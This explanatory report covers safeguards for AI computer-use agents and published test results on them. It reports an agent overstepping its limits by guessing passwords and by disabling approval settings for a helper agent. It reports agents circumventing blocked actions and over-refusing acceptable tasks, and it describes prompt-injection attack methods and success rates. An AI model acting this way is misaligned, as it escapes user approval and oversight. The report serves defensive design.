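Google's sample code for carrying out actions does none of this. When it receives a call to a function it doesn't recognise, it prints a warning and returns an ordinary result with a new screenshot. If a developer added `yield_to_user` and changed nothing else, the model's call to it would not hand control to anyone, and the result would contain no error.

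OpenAI offers more help with the screen itself. Its guide links to a booking demo that fills in a fictional reservation and asks for approval before submitting it. A person can watch the browser there, take control, give it back or stop the run. Developers who rent a browser may get part of this from the hosting company. Steel, for example, has a live viewer where an operator can watch the browser while the agent uses it.

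### Checking each action

OpenAI tells developers to check permissions before executing an action, and not to treat the model's request as the user's permission.

This is difficult for the train ticket because the application may receive only a left click at 812 across and 640 down, which doesn't reveal that the click will spend 48 euros. The application has to look up what is at that position, as OpenAI's parcel program does.

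Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the guide to a separate tool for web pages, describes an easier method. The model can identify an element on the page by a reference such as `ref_12`, and the application can look up that element and find a button labelled "Pay €48.00". But the website chooses the label, so a malicious site could label its payment button "Continue". A stricter application would ask for confirmation before any click on a checkout page.

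A check that covers only clicks can also miss the payment. In Google's format, the action for typing text has an option to press Enter afterwards, and Enter often submits a form. A single typing action could therefore enter the card's security code and buy the ticket.

#### Several actions at once

The model might return three actions in one batch: ticking the box for the railway's terms, typing the security code and clicking "Pay". An application that checked only the first action would let the payment through unchecked. OpenAI tells developers to stop a batch before the first action that needs confirmation. Anthropic likewise advises checking before each action, because one batch can complete a multi-step task.

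If the user declines an action, the application has to tell the model which actions ran and which didn't. Otherwise the model may continue as if it had bought the ticket. Anthropic's format has a separate result for each action, so the application can mark the declined action as an error and every later one as not executed. OpenAI's computer tool takes one screenshot as the result of the whole batch, so the application presumably has to list the actions it didn't run in an extra message.

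Anthropic also has a setting that limits the model to one action per reply. The application then never has to split a batch, but the agent takes longer because it needs more exchanges with the API.

#### The wrong train

According to Anthropic, the browser built into Claude Cowork compares each action with what the user asked for. This check could catch an agent choosing a Saturday train when the user asked for another day, which a rule about payments would miss. To match it, a developer would have to run a second model alongside the first, or use ordinary code to compare the date on the page with the date in the request.

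OpenAI's Decisions feature is a narrower way to control the choice. The application supplies a list of complete actions, the model picks one, and the application carries it out. For example, the application could read the three cheapest Friday trains from the page and offer only those. The model could not then pick a Saturday train, but the developer has to understand the railway's site well enough to build the list.

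### When the model writes code

When GPT-6 Astra writes scripts, as OpenAI recommends, a single script could search for trains, pick the cheapest, fill in the form and pay. The application receives only one request, to run the script, so it cannot stop to ask the user between steps unless the developer has built a way to do so.

Approving the script in advance differs from approving each click, because the script's effect can depend on what the page contains when it runs. For example, a line of code that clicks the last button on the page might open a seat map now but complete the purchase if the railway later rearranges its checkout.

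OpenAI therefore tells developers to enforce permissions in the runtime (the environment that runs the script) and in the helper functions that the script can call. A developer could write one helper that searches for trains, one that fills in the passenger's name, and one that gets the user's approval and then makes the payment. The model could combine these helpers in any way, but it could pay only through the one that requires approval.

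This protects the user only if the script has no other way to click. OpenAI's JavaScript example gives the script the main controls of Playwright, a common browser automation library, which let it press any button on the page. The script could also remove a block on web requests that the developer had set up through Playwright.

OpenAI warns that the usual ways of hiding the more dangerous functions from the script in Node.js and Python are not security boundaries. It recommends running the script in a disposable container or virtual machine, separate from the program that holds the API credentials. The developer can then restrict the container's network access from outside, where the script can't change the settings. If the railway uses another company to process cards, a network rule could block that company's address until the user approves the payment.

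OpenAI's sample client stops waiting for a script after 30 seconds but doesn't stop the script. A slow script could buy the ticket after the application had reported a failure, so the runtime must end the script when the time limit expires.

Anthropic's browser tool can run JavaScript that Claude writes, but this ability is off by default because it increases what a manipulated page could make Claude do. The code has the page's full privileges, including access to its cookies, and Anthropic advises developers to enable it only in sessions that hold no credentials. By that standard, Claude shouldn't run its own JavaScript while logged in to the railway's site. OpenAI's business controls similarly make access through Chrome's debugging interface a separate permission that administrators can turn off.

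A developer could also combine the two methods, using scripts to search the timetable and the computer tool to complete the checkout. The application would then receive the payment click as a separate action that it could check.

### Limiting what the browser can reach

All three providers advise developers to run the agent in an isolated browser, container or virtual machine. In OpenAI's *Computer Use Agents in Daytona Sandboxes* (2026), for instance, the agent works on a rented Linux desktop, and a small piece of code translates its actions into commands for that desktop. If the browser runs on the developer's own machine, OpenAI recommends disabling extensions and file access where possible, and withholding the machine's environment variables, which often contain passwords and keys.

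Isolating the agent's browser protects the developer's computer. Even with perfect isolation, the agent can still spend the user's money on the wrong ticket, because it needs access to the railway account to do its job.

#### Choosing the sites

The safest of OpenAI's sample containers has no internet access, so it can't be used for online tasks such as buying a ticket. For these, OpenAI advises allowing only the sites the task requires. Google considers a blocklist a good start but an allowlist more secure.

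Allowing only the railway's address might not be enough, because the checkout may load a form from a card processor and the user's bank may open its own page to verify the payment. If the developer forgets either one, the purchase will fail at the last step. If the developer instead allows every site, the application loses its protection against being led to a copy of the railway's site.

The application also has to check that each address is an ordinary web address. Anthropic tells Claude to open only these, but its API doesn't enforce this or the other limits on the tool's inputs. Without the check, Claude could open a file on the machine that runs the browser.

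The developer needs similar limits on file uploads. Anthropic turns uploads off by default because a malicious page could otherwise get Claude to send it any file the application can read. If the railway required proof for a student discount, the developer could enable uploads but restrict them to one folder containing only that document. Anthropic warns against using the download folder for this, since a page could then trigger a download and have the agent send the file elsewhere.

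#### Keeping secrets off the screen

The developer can keep the railway password from the model, as OpenAI and Anthropic both advise, by having the user type it during a takeover or having the application fill it in from a password store. Before filling it in, the application should check that the browser is on the railway's real site, or it may give the password to an impostor site. The application needs to tell the model only that the login succeeded.

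Card numbers need extra care because many sites display the digits as the user types, while a password usually appears as dots. If the application resumes screenshots while the checkout page is still open, the next image could contain the full card number. The application has to cover that part of the image or wait to resume screenshots until the number has disappeared. If the tool also returns the page's text, the application has to remove the number from there too.

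Anthropic recommends a dedicated account with few privileges for tasks that require a login. A company that buys tickets for its staff could create a railway account that can book tickets but not change the billing details. A service that works with customers' own accounts usually can't do this.

### Stopping in time and checking the result

An agent that gets stuck can repeat the same steps indefinitely, so the providers' sample loops all have a limit.

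| Sample | Limit | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Google's loop | 5 turns | The program closes the browser |
| Anthropic's loop | 10 turns | The program returns the conversation, as it does when a task is complete |
| OpenAI's loop for scripts | 20 replies | The program reports an error and advises inspecting the last result |

Buying a ticket could easily take more than five turns, so the developer would have to raise Google's limit. A more serious problem arises if the limit takes effect just after the agent has clicked "Pay" and the program simply closes the browser. The user then doesn't know whether the purchase went through and may buy a second ticket. OpenAI's error at least prompts someone to check. OpenAI also advises developers to support cancellation, which creates the same uncertainty if the user cancels just after the click.

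The application should do its own check of the purchase. OpenAI warns developers not to rely only on the model's final answer, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking. For the ticket, the application could open the railway account's order list and look for one Friday ticket at 48 euros.

An old order could make this check succeed by mistake. OpenAI's sample that types a note on a Linux desktop handles a similar problem by not running if the note already exists. The ticket application could record the existing orders before each run and look for a new one afterwards.

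A record of what happened is also useful if the user later disputes the purchase. Google recommends logging the prompts, screenshots, proposed actions, safety responses and the actions the application carried out. Steel adds that a browser recording doesn't replace these logs, presumably because a video would show the click on "Pay" but not whether the user had approved it.

### Buying the ticket in three ways

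The table shows what happens during the purchase in OpenAI's cloud browser, in a bare API loop and in an application with the checks described above. A dash means the agent proceeds without involving anyone.

| Step | Cloud browser | Bare API loop | Application with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the railway's site | User approves the site | – | –, because the site is on the allowlist |
| Log in | User fills in the sign-in form | –, if the prompt contains the password | User takes over |
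| Choose a train and enter the passenger's name | – | – | –, if the request allowed the use of these details |
| Enter the card number | User can take over to type it | –, if the prompt contains the number | User takes over |
| Pay 48 euros | User confirms in the chat | No reliable stop | User confirms |
| Check the order | – | – | –, because the application checks it |

The cloud browser skips the first question if the user has already allowed the site. The user may also have to complete the payment. Operator would have handed the card form to the user.

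In the bare loop, the developer has connected a model to a browser and added no rules. If the prompt doesn't contain the password, the model will probably ask for it in plain text, and the loop will treat the question as the end of the task. The obvious workaround is to put the password and card number in the prompt, which lets the agent reach the checkout without anyone's help.

The model may have learned in training to ask before paying, but the loop would again treat its question as the end of the task. Google's loop would then close the browser, and the user could lose the half-finished booking. If the model doesn't ask, the purchase goes ahead without anyone's approval. Google's API should attach a request for confirmation to a checkout, but its sample loop doesn't look for one. OpenAI's safety checks are less likely to flag an ordinary railway site, and if they did, Steel's starter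 code would acknowledge the warning automatically.

The user's bank may still ask the cardholder to approve the payment, for instance in its own app. This could stop an unwanted purchase, but the developer can't rely on it because banks don't ask every time.

The application with checks first explains the risks and gets the user's consent to computer use, as Anthropic recommends. The agent works in a fresh browser that can reach only the sites of the railway, its card processor and the bank. The user types the password and card number during takeovers, when the application takes no screenshots.

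Before paying, the application reads the total from the page instead of relying on the model's description. The site may have added a four-euro seat reservation by default, raising the price to 52 euros. The application can refuse to pay more than 48 euros, or show the user the new price and ask for approval. Once the user approves, it checks again that the price and the button haven't changed, clicks "Pay" and looks for the new order. It then ends the session so that the next task doesn't start with access to the railway account.

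This version stops for the user three times after the initial consent. A developer could reduce that to one by storing the password and card details in a separate service that fills them in without showing them to the model. At the remaining stop, the user would approve both sending the card number and paying. The developer would then have to protect customers' stored passwords and card details.

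### Who supplies each safeguard

The table assumes that the developer runs or rents the browser. OpenAI's hosted browser for the Agents API changes who supplies the isolation.

| Safeguard | First-party product | OpenAI's API | Google's API | Anthropic's API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Provider, or the user's own browser | Developer, with a demo to adapt | Developer, with `yield_to_user` as a starting point | Developer |
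| Confirmation | Provider | Model may ask in text; developer enforces the rule | Google flags the action; developer asks the user | Model may ask in text; developer enforces the rule |
| Watch mode | Provider, in Operator and ChatGPT agent | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Site block | Provider, with further limits set by users or administrators | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Injection scan | Provider | OpenAI, for the computer tool; none documented for scripts | Google, if the developer turns it on | Anthropic, on by default |
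| Isolation | Provider for a remote browser; user for a browser extension | Developer or hosting company | Developer or hosting company | Developer or hosting company |

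## How well do the safeguards work?

The most informative tests run the same model with and without added safeguards, because the difference shows how much the safeguards contribute. OpenAI and Anthropic each published such tests of their own safeguards in 2026. Both companies mostly used tasks that were likely to go wrong, so the failure rates are probably higher than in everyday use.

### Adding a confirmation policy or a second model

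OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which agents worked on the web and in realistic email, messaging, sales and project-management software. OpenAI deliberately gave the tasks ambiguous instructions, easily confused items and complicated permissions, but every task had a safe solution. It counted how often each model caused an outcome the user didn't intend, such as an unauthorised purchase.

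OpenAI ran each model with and without a confirmation policy, which is written instructions on when to stop and get the user's approval. Users get this policy by default. The table compares GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Unintended outcome | Sol alone | Sol with policy | Astra alone | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
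| Leak of private data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy more than halved the overall rate for Sol and the two smaller GPT-5.6 models. It made much less difference to Astra, presumably because Astra's training had already made it careful. Astra without the policy did better than Sol with it, so a developer using an older model might gain more from upgrading than from writing better instructions.

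The policy worked best against unauthorised transactions and had no clear effect on Astra's data leaks. This may be because a purchase is easy to recognise, while private data can leak through an ordinary form or message. The test doesn't measure confirmation recall, which is how often the agent asks for approval at steps that need it. An agent can avoid a bad outcome by asking for approval or by choosing a safer action, and OpenAI doesn't separate the two.

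OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a test that comes closer to comparing an API with a product. OpenAI connected several models to generic software that used the standard computer-use tools from its own API and Anthropic's. The software had no confirmation policy and no Auto-review, a second model that checks certain actions and blocks unsafe ones. Sol caused a bad outcome in 22.0% of cases and Astra in 2.4%. With Auto-review, the rates fell to 4.3% for Sol and 1.8% for Astra.

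Sol was therefore about five times as likely to cause harm in the bare setup as with one of the safeguards that OpenAI's products normally include. The difference was small for Astra. This comparison is partial because a finished product also has site permissions, a takeover screen and a user who may object.

Claude Opus 5 caused a bad outcome in 11.5% of cases and Claude Fable 5.1 in 9.5%, both without the extra protections in Anthropic's products. OpenAI chose the tasks, so these scores are weak evidence about which company's agent is safer.

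OpenAI also tested Auto-review itself, using edited records of its employees' dots, the always-on agents described earlier. The edits made an action no longer allowed, for instance by deleting the sentence in which the user gave permission. Auto-review caught most of these actions but did slightly worse when it was unclear what the user had authorised. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code had a similar weakness.

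Astra performed about equally well in two OpenAI products, each with its own confirmation policy. In a harder version of the workplace test, the rate of severe unintended outcomes was 0.84% in dots and slightly higher in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This suggests that having such safeguards matters much more than which product's version is used, at least for models that need them.

### Attacks on Claude in the browser

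Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 includes a prompt injection test in 129 browser environments that Claude had not seen in training. Professional testers wrote the attacks, and Anthropic made sure Claude would encounter the planted text in each environment. The attacker had ten attempts per environment, and a program checked whether Claude had carried out the planted instruction.

Anthropic ran the models inside Claude Cowork, first without safeguards and then with auto mode, which scans incoming content and checks Claude's proposed actions. The figures below are for models using extended thinking, in which Claude reasons at length before acting.

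| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Environments breached | Successful attempts, auto mode | Environments breached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 | 0.08% | 1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 | 0% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 | 0% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 | 0% | 0 |

With Opus 4.8, auto mode reduced the number of successful attacks from about 400 to one. This is strong evidence that safeguards outside the main model can help, even when the model is easy to fool. But a test with no successful attacks can't show that the risk is zero, because if attacks could succeed in about 2% of similar environments, a test of 129 environments would still have a reasonable chance of finding none.

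The test also shows that a more capable model isn't necessarily more resistant to prompt injection. Mythos 5 was nearly as vulnerable as Opus 4.8, while Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate of successful attacks without safeguards.

#### Scanning alone

Anthropic's API scans incoming content by default, but the developer has to build the check on outgoing actions. Anthropic's test on full desktops measures scanning on its own, while its browser test only compares using no safeguards with using both checks together.

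The desktop test had 14 scenarios. Shade, an automated attack tool from the security company Gray Swan, adapted its attacks to the scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. With extended thinking, Opus 4.8 followed Shade's instructions in 7.14% of attempts without safeguards and 5.11% with scanning, but the number of scenarios in which at least one attack worked rose from seven to eight. For Sonnet 5, scanning reduced successful attempts from 2.25% to 1.46%, and the number of scenarios with a successful attack stayed at four.

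Scanning made each attempt less likely to succeed but did little to stop an attacker who could keep trying. The browser and desktop tests used different attacks, so they can't show exactly how much the check on actions adds. Still, the results suggest that a developer shouldn't rely on scanning alone, especially with an older model.

Opus 5 did much better in the desktop test. Even without safeguards, 0.54% of attack attempts succeeded, all in a single scenario, and scanning lowered this to 0.25%. Anthropic points out that its attackers could optimise against the exact scenario and try many times without anyone noticing, which real attackers usually can't do.

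### Attacks on OpenAI's agents

OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red to train and test its models. OpenAI reports that in a test of attacks hidden in outside content, Sol resisted 96.23% and Astra 99.79%.

OpenAI then tested dots, which read new emails without the user present. The attacker knew the dots' confirmation policy and which tools they could use. In each of 100 runs, OpenAI sent a dot 500 emails, of which 166 were malicious. None of the 16,600 malicious emails succeeded. In another test, the attacker kept rewriting a single email based on what the dot did. None of the attacker's 2,638 attempts, made in 100 separate chains, succeeded.

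Attempts within a chain resemble one another, so the number of chains is a better measure of the test's sample size than the number of attempts. Even with no successes in 100 chains, the true success rate could be as high as about 3%.

Human testers found weaknesses that these automated tests didn't. Early versions of dots didn't always handle sensitive information properly or ask for confirmation when they should have. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy and repeated some of the scenarios. The changes worked in those scenarios, even when the user had told the dot never to ask permission. OpenAI says some known vulnerabilities remain. Exploiting them typically took a lot of preparation and either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques.

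### A shared benchmark

Gray Swan also runs competitions in which people try to hijack AI agents. It used attacks from these competitions to build a benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and several AI companies. The benchmark lets companies compare models on attacks that outsiders created, though it covers coding and other tool use as well as computer use.

Anthropic used 1,130 of these attacks and estimated how often an attacker would succeed at least once in 15 attempts.

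| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards. It reached the others through their public APIs, which may or may not have had some.

OpenAI reports rates of 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol, but on a larger set of 1,810 attacks. Sol's rate differs between the two sets, so Astra's 8.5% can't be compared directly with Opus 5's 2.0%. Sol was tested on both sets, and Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's on the smaller set, while Astra's was about a third of Sol's on the larger one. This rough comparison suggests Opus 5 is harder to hijack, although the added attacks may have been unusually effective against OpenAI's models.

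Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's attacks, but an attacker with 15 attempts could succeed 8.5% of the time on Gray Swan's benchmark. One likely reason for the difference is that OpenAI had trained Astra against earlier versions of GPT-Red, while Gray Swan's attacks came from people with many different ideas.

There is much less evidence about Google's API than about the other two. In a 2026 comparison of what AI companies publish about prompt injection, VentureBeat listed no benchmark for the Gemini 3 models. Anthropic included Gemini 3.1 Pro in its Gray Swan test but warned that the result wasn't directly comparable, because competitors had developed some of the attacks against that model.

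### Refusals and barriers

Anthropic tested its models on 112 harmful computer-use tasks involving surveillance, harmful content or large-scale abuse. Opus 5 refused 93.75% of them, up from 81.70% for Opus 4.8. The improvement was mainly in tasks that involved compiling information on private individuals or forging documents. Anthropic ran the test without added safeguards, so API developers should see roughly the same behaviour.

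At a refusal rate of nearly 94%, about seven of the 112 tasks still went ahead, and a refused user can rephrase the request and try again.

To test whether agents try to get around a block, OpenAI started each task just after Auto-review had denied an action. Sol tried to get around the denial in 5% of runs, usually by retrying something very similar, and Astra never did. Both models did worse when the barrier came from the software they were working in, such as an "access denied" error. In 64% of those runs, Sol looked for another way to do what the barrier was meant to prevent, and Astra did so in 19%.

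Most of these cases were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran them without its other safeguards, many of which would plausibly have stopped the model. But the results matter for site blocking. If a company blocks its payroll site, a persistent agent might look for the salaries in a shared spreadsheet. A blocklist doesn't prevent this, so the company also has to restrict access to the data.

### Independent tests of asking for permission

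In Tang and colleagues' test of deceptive page designs, Operator consulted the user more readily than general-purpose models connected to a browser did. But the agents differed in both model and software, so the test can't show how much of the difference came from Operator's software.

The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises before its release. According to the summary in OpenAI's system card, Astra often asked the user for permission to perform certain actions (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of these cases, its reasoning showed that it had recognised the messages as automated.

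The exercises were very different from booking a hotel, but the finding is relevant to API developers. An application might send "continue" whenever the model stops without proposing an action, to keep a task moving, and Astra may treat that message as permission. A product that waits for the user to press a button avoids this problem, provided that only the user can press it.

The agent's instructions also made a large difference. Astra attacked systems outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, but in two of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out.

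Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, examined Astra for three days and found that it mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo therefore concluded that Astra's low rate of bad behaviour was not substantial evidence of its safety. Apollo wasn't testing shopping or email, but the same doubt applies to some extent to any test a model can recognise.

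### The 2025 baselines

In its original tests of Operator, OpenAI measured confirmations on 607 tasks covering 20 kinds of risky action and found the 92% recall mentioned earlier. OpenAI (2025) later repeated several tests on the o3 version.

| Test | Original Operator | o3 version |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for confirmation when it should have | 92% | 94% |
| Refused illicit activities | 97% | 100% |
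| Refused acceptable tasks | 30% | 13% |
| Followed a planted instruction | 23% | 20% |

Confirmations improved only slightly, but the o3 version asked before every financial transaction in the test. It also refused far fewer acceptable tasks, which matters because users may abandon a safer agent if it keeps refusing ordinary tasks. API developers did not get these improvements because they were still using the older model.

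OpenAI ran the injection test on 31 scenarios that had each fooled an earlier version of the model. Without safeguards, the model followed the planted instructions in 62% of them. Written instructions, the easiest safeguard for an API developer to add, lowered this to 47%, and further training to 23%.

Operator's separate monitor for hostile text caught 76 of 77 attacks, and the one it missed didn't work on Operator. The monitor raised false alarms on 46 of 13,704 normal screens, or about one in 300. If a typical task takes 50 screens, that means about one unnecessary interruption every six tasks.

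OpenAI reports that 90% of the monitor's alarms in the attack test were correct, but the share would be much lower in everyday use because attacks are rarer. If one screen in 10,000 contained an attack, the monitor would catch it and raise about 34 false alarms on the others. Users who see mostly false alarms may start to ignore them.

Newer products didn't improve on every measure, since ChatGPT agent refused fewer high-stakes financial tasks than either version of Operator.

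#### Anthropic's pilot

Anthropic tested its Chrome extension on 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios before the August 2025 pilot. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. On a smaller set of attacks designed for browsers, the safeguards reduced the rate from 35.7% to zero.

Anthropic ran these tests in autonomous mode, in which Claude acted without asking the user, so they measure Claude's training and the automatic safeguards, not confirmations. A user who had to approve each risky step might have stopped some of the remaining attacks.

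The original safeguards did less well against a later attacker. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it tested the new version of the extension and the pilot version against an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts per environment.

| Model | No safeguards | Pilot safeguards | New safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
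| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The pilot safeguards halved the attack success rate in the original test. Against the newer attacker, they reduced it by less than a quarter, and for Opus 4.5 by only a twentieth. Anthropic based each figure on about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so the broad pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. An old success rate is therefore a poor guide to current safety, and providers need to keep updating their safeguards, as do developers who build similar checks.

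### Failures outside the test set

Some failures have occurred in real work. Anthropic monitors how its staff use new models before release, and the Claude Opus 5 system card reports that an early version of the model started guessing passwords after it was accidentally logged out of a service.

The model tried to get past the login page by guessing the password instead of leaving the login to the user. Keeping the password out of the model's context wouldn't have prevented this, but an application could prevent it by blocking the agent from typing into any password field. Anthropic describes such attempts to gain illegitimate access as rare, and this version of the model was never released to customers.

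OpenAI found a different problem when it replayed 54,218 of its employees' past Codex tasks with Astra, using a simulator in place of the real tools. In one task, a user wanted an hourly helper to monitor failing code checks, fix them and merge the changes when certain conditions were met. Without asking, Astra gave the helper every available permission and turned off the setting that required approval for each action.

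OpenAI reports that monitoring flagged 34 serious cases like this among the 54,218 tasks (0.06%), compared with 73 for Sol. The rate is low, but an agent that turns off approvals for another agent removes every later confirmation. This is a good reason to put approval settings where the agent can't change them.

OpenAI now also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions while customers use it, including through the API. If the monitor interrupts a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. OpenAI says that in the API, the task stops. API developers therefore get some protection against such failures without building anything, but their customers can't approve a legitimate action that the monitor stopped by mistake.

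### Missed confirmations over a whole task

An agent that asks for confirmation at 90% of the steps that need it can still often miss one in a task with several such steps. Suppose an agent planning a trip has to send passport details, accept the airline's terms, pay for a flight, pay for a hotel and email the itinerary to a colleague. If it has a 90% chance of asking at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of the five is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

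| Chance of asking at each step | At least one miss in five steps | At least one miss in ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 41% | 65% |
| 92%, as for the original Operator | 34% | 57% |
| 94%, as for the o3 version | 27% | 46% |
| 99% | 5% | 10% |

Small improvements in recall matter more over a long task than they appear to. To keep the chance of missing a needed confirmation below 5% over five steps that each require one, the agent would have to ask about 99% of the time.

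A missed confirmation does no harm if the agent was doing the right thing. Asking also doesn't prevent every mistake, because users approve some unwanted actions. If an agent asked at 92% of the steps that needed approval, and users then blocked about 60% of unwanted actions, as the first group in Yan's study did, they would stop only about 55% of all unwanted actions at those steps.

#### Why misses cluster

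Real misses aren't independent, because they usually have a common cause. The o3 version of Operator asked for confirmation before every financial transaction in the test but at only 94% of risky steps overall, so all of its misses were in other kinds of action. A task with five payments might be quite safe, but a task with five steps of a kind the model often misses could be much riskier than the table suggests.

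Clustering can also lower the chance that a given task contains a miss. In an extreme case, an agent might ask for confirmation at every risky step in nine tasks out of ten and at none in the tenth. Its recall would still be 90%, but only 10% of tasks with five risky steps would contain a miss, instead of the 41% expected if misses were independent. In those tasks, however, the agent would skip all five confirmations.

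Prompt injection results show the same pattern. In Anthropic's desktop test, about 15 of 2,800 attacks succeeded against Opus 5 with extended thinking and no safeguards, all in one of the 14 scenarios. If each attack had the same independent chance of success, about nine scenarios would have had at least one breach. The model seems to have had a specific weakness in that one scenario.

Earlier Claude models had more such weaknesses. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, Gray Swan found that strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rate after 100 would have been about 99%. Evidently, some situations were much harder to attack than others, and extra attempts didn't help there.

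A low success rate for one attempt can be misleading when an attacker can try repeatedly. In tests on a graphical interface without safeguards, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. With safeguards, the rate within 200 attempts was still 57.1%, VentureBeat reports. An attacker can make something like these repeated attempts with little extra effort by planting the same text on many websites or sending it to many people.

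Longer sessions create more chances for mistakes even without an attacker. OpenAI gave dots a series of related tasks in which the user's permissions changed along the way, often without the user saying so. Dots exceeded their permissions in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. None of these cases were severe. Typically, dots carried information from one task into an unrelated one.

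Safeguards can also share weaknesses. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat auto mode's two checks independently. This makes a joint failure less likely, but both checks are models, and in Claude in Chrome a message planted in the latest screenshot could mislead both. A rule in ordinary code, such as a spending limit, is less likely to fail along with them.

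## Why do the APIs leave so much to developers, and could providers change that?

A computer-use API returns a proposed action, and the developer's application carries it out on a machine that the provider has no connection to, such as a rented browser, an office desktop or a phone. To offer takeover, the provider would need a live link to that machine and a window in the application where the customer could type, and it normally has neither.

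Some customers prefer this arrangement. Anthropic points out that screenshots, keystrokes and files from a session stay in the developer's environment, which makes the tool eligible for zero data retention, an option for customers who don't want the provider to store their data. A hospital with strict rules about patient records might accept this setup but refuse to open the same records in a provider's browser.

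### Work with nobody to ask

Many API tasks run without a user. Google lists website testing and repetitive data entry among the uses of its API. Because computer use can be slow, Anthropic suggests using it for software testing and background research. Suppose a shop tests its own checkout every night with a fake card. If the API required a person to approve each payment, the test would stall without making anyone safer. In October 2026, OpenAI added scheduled tasks to the Agents API and let agents schedule their own follow-up work, which makes unattended runs easier to set up.

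Developers also know what their agents are authorised to do, which the provider may not. A company might let its agent refund any customer up to 20 euros, and its own software can check that limit exactly. The provider would see a click on "Refund" and have to guess whether anyone had authorised it. Mistakes are also more serious in some applications than in others, since a wrong click in a video game test is harmless but a wrong change to a medical record could injure someone.

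These are good reasons to let developers change the settings, but they don't justify weak defaults. The shop could turn off payment confirmations for its nightly test, as Google's API allows, and everyone else could keep them.

### The case for stronger defaults

Defaults matter most for developers who copy sample code and change little, and some of those samples acknowledge warnings automatically. In May 2026, the confirmation function in Google's sample waited until someone typed yes or no, but the current one approves the action without waiting. Restoring the old behaviour would take a few lines of code.

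The people harmed usually didn't choose the settings. Someone who buys a ticket through a travel app can't see whether its developer has disabled the financial policy, and a stranger who receives a misdirected email can't see the settings either. The developer saves the work of building an approval screen and may lose only a refund when something goes wrong. This argument applies more to a small start-up in a hurry to launch than to a large company, which also has its reputation to protect.

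Stricter defaults can backfire by causing false alarms, and also by leading developers who dislike a computer-use tool's rules to avoid the tool altogether. OpenAI tells developers that a model doesn't need the built-in tool to operate a browser. They can define an ordinary function that clicks a button and have the model call it. If the function returns text instead of screenshots, OpenAI may find it hard to tell that a real website is involved.

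A default therefore has to be tolerable enough for developers to keep it. They would probably keep a scan that rarely interrupts or a confirmation before payments, but probably not a required approval for every cookie banner.

### What a provider can enforce

The table assumes that the developer runs the browser and uses the provider's computer-use tool.

| Safeguard | What the provider can do through the API | What it can't do |
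|---|---|---|
| Injection scan | Scan each screenshot and stop the task | Scan anything the application doesn't send |
| Confirmation | Withhold an action until it receives an acknowledgement | Tell whether a person or a program sent the acknowledgement |
| Site block | Decline to propose opening a known address | Stop the browser from loading a site |
| Takeover | Decline to propose typing a password | Stop the application from typing one |
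| Watch mode | Require a report that the user is active | Check that the report is true |
| Isolation | Give advice and sample code | See what else the machine can reach |

OpenAI's computer tool and Google's API send a flagged action along with its warning. Providers could instead send only the warning and withhold the action until the application acknowledges it, as OpenAI can already do for browser controls that it calls through MCP.

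An application with no code for handling warnings, such as one built on Google's main sample loop, would then stop at a warning instead of continuing. Each flagged action would need an extra exchange with the API. The change would also interrupt existing applications whenever a warning arrived, so a provider would probably save it for a new version of its tool. The change would not stop programs from acknowledging every warning automatically.

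Monitoring can come too late to prevent the first harmful step. OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-6 Astra runs asynchronously, so the agent can keep acting during a check. By the time the check stops the task, the application may already have sent an email.

#### Addresses and passwords

A provider can block a website reliably only if it knows the actual address of the page the browser has open. In Google's sample code, the application itself writes this address as text and sends it with each screenshot. A faulty or dishonest application could send the wrong address, and Google would have no independent way to check it.

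The provider sees the address when the model proposes to open a page directly. The May 2026 version of Google's guide documents a `navigate` action that contains the full address, and a provider could refuse to return this action when the address leads to a gambling site. But the model can also reach that site by clicking a link, and a click action contains only coordinates. An ordinary-looking address may also redirect the browser somewhere else.

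A provider can train its model not to type passwords, but the developer's application can still type them without involving the model. A provider could also scan prompts for passwords and return an error when it finds one, but Anthropic's guide currently suggests putting passwords in prompts.

#### Proving that a person approved

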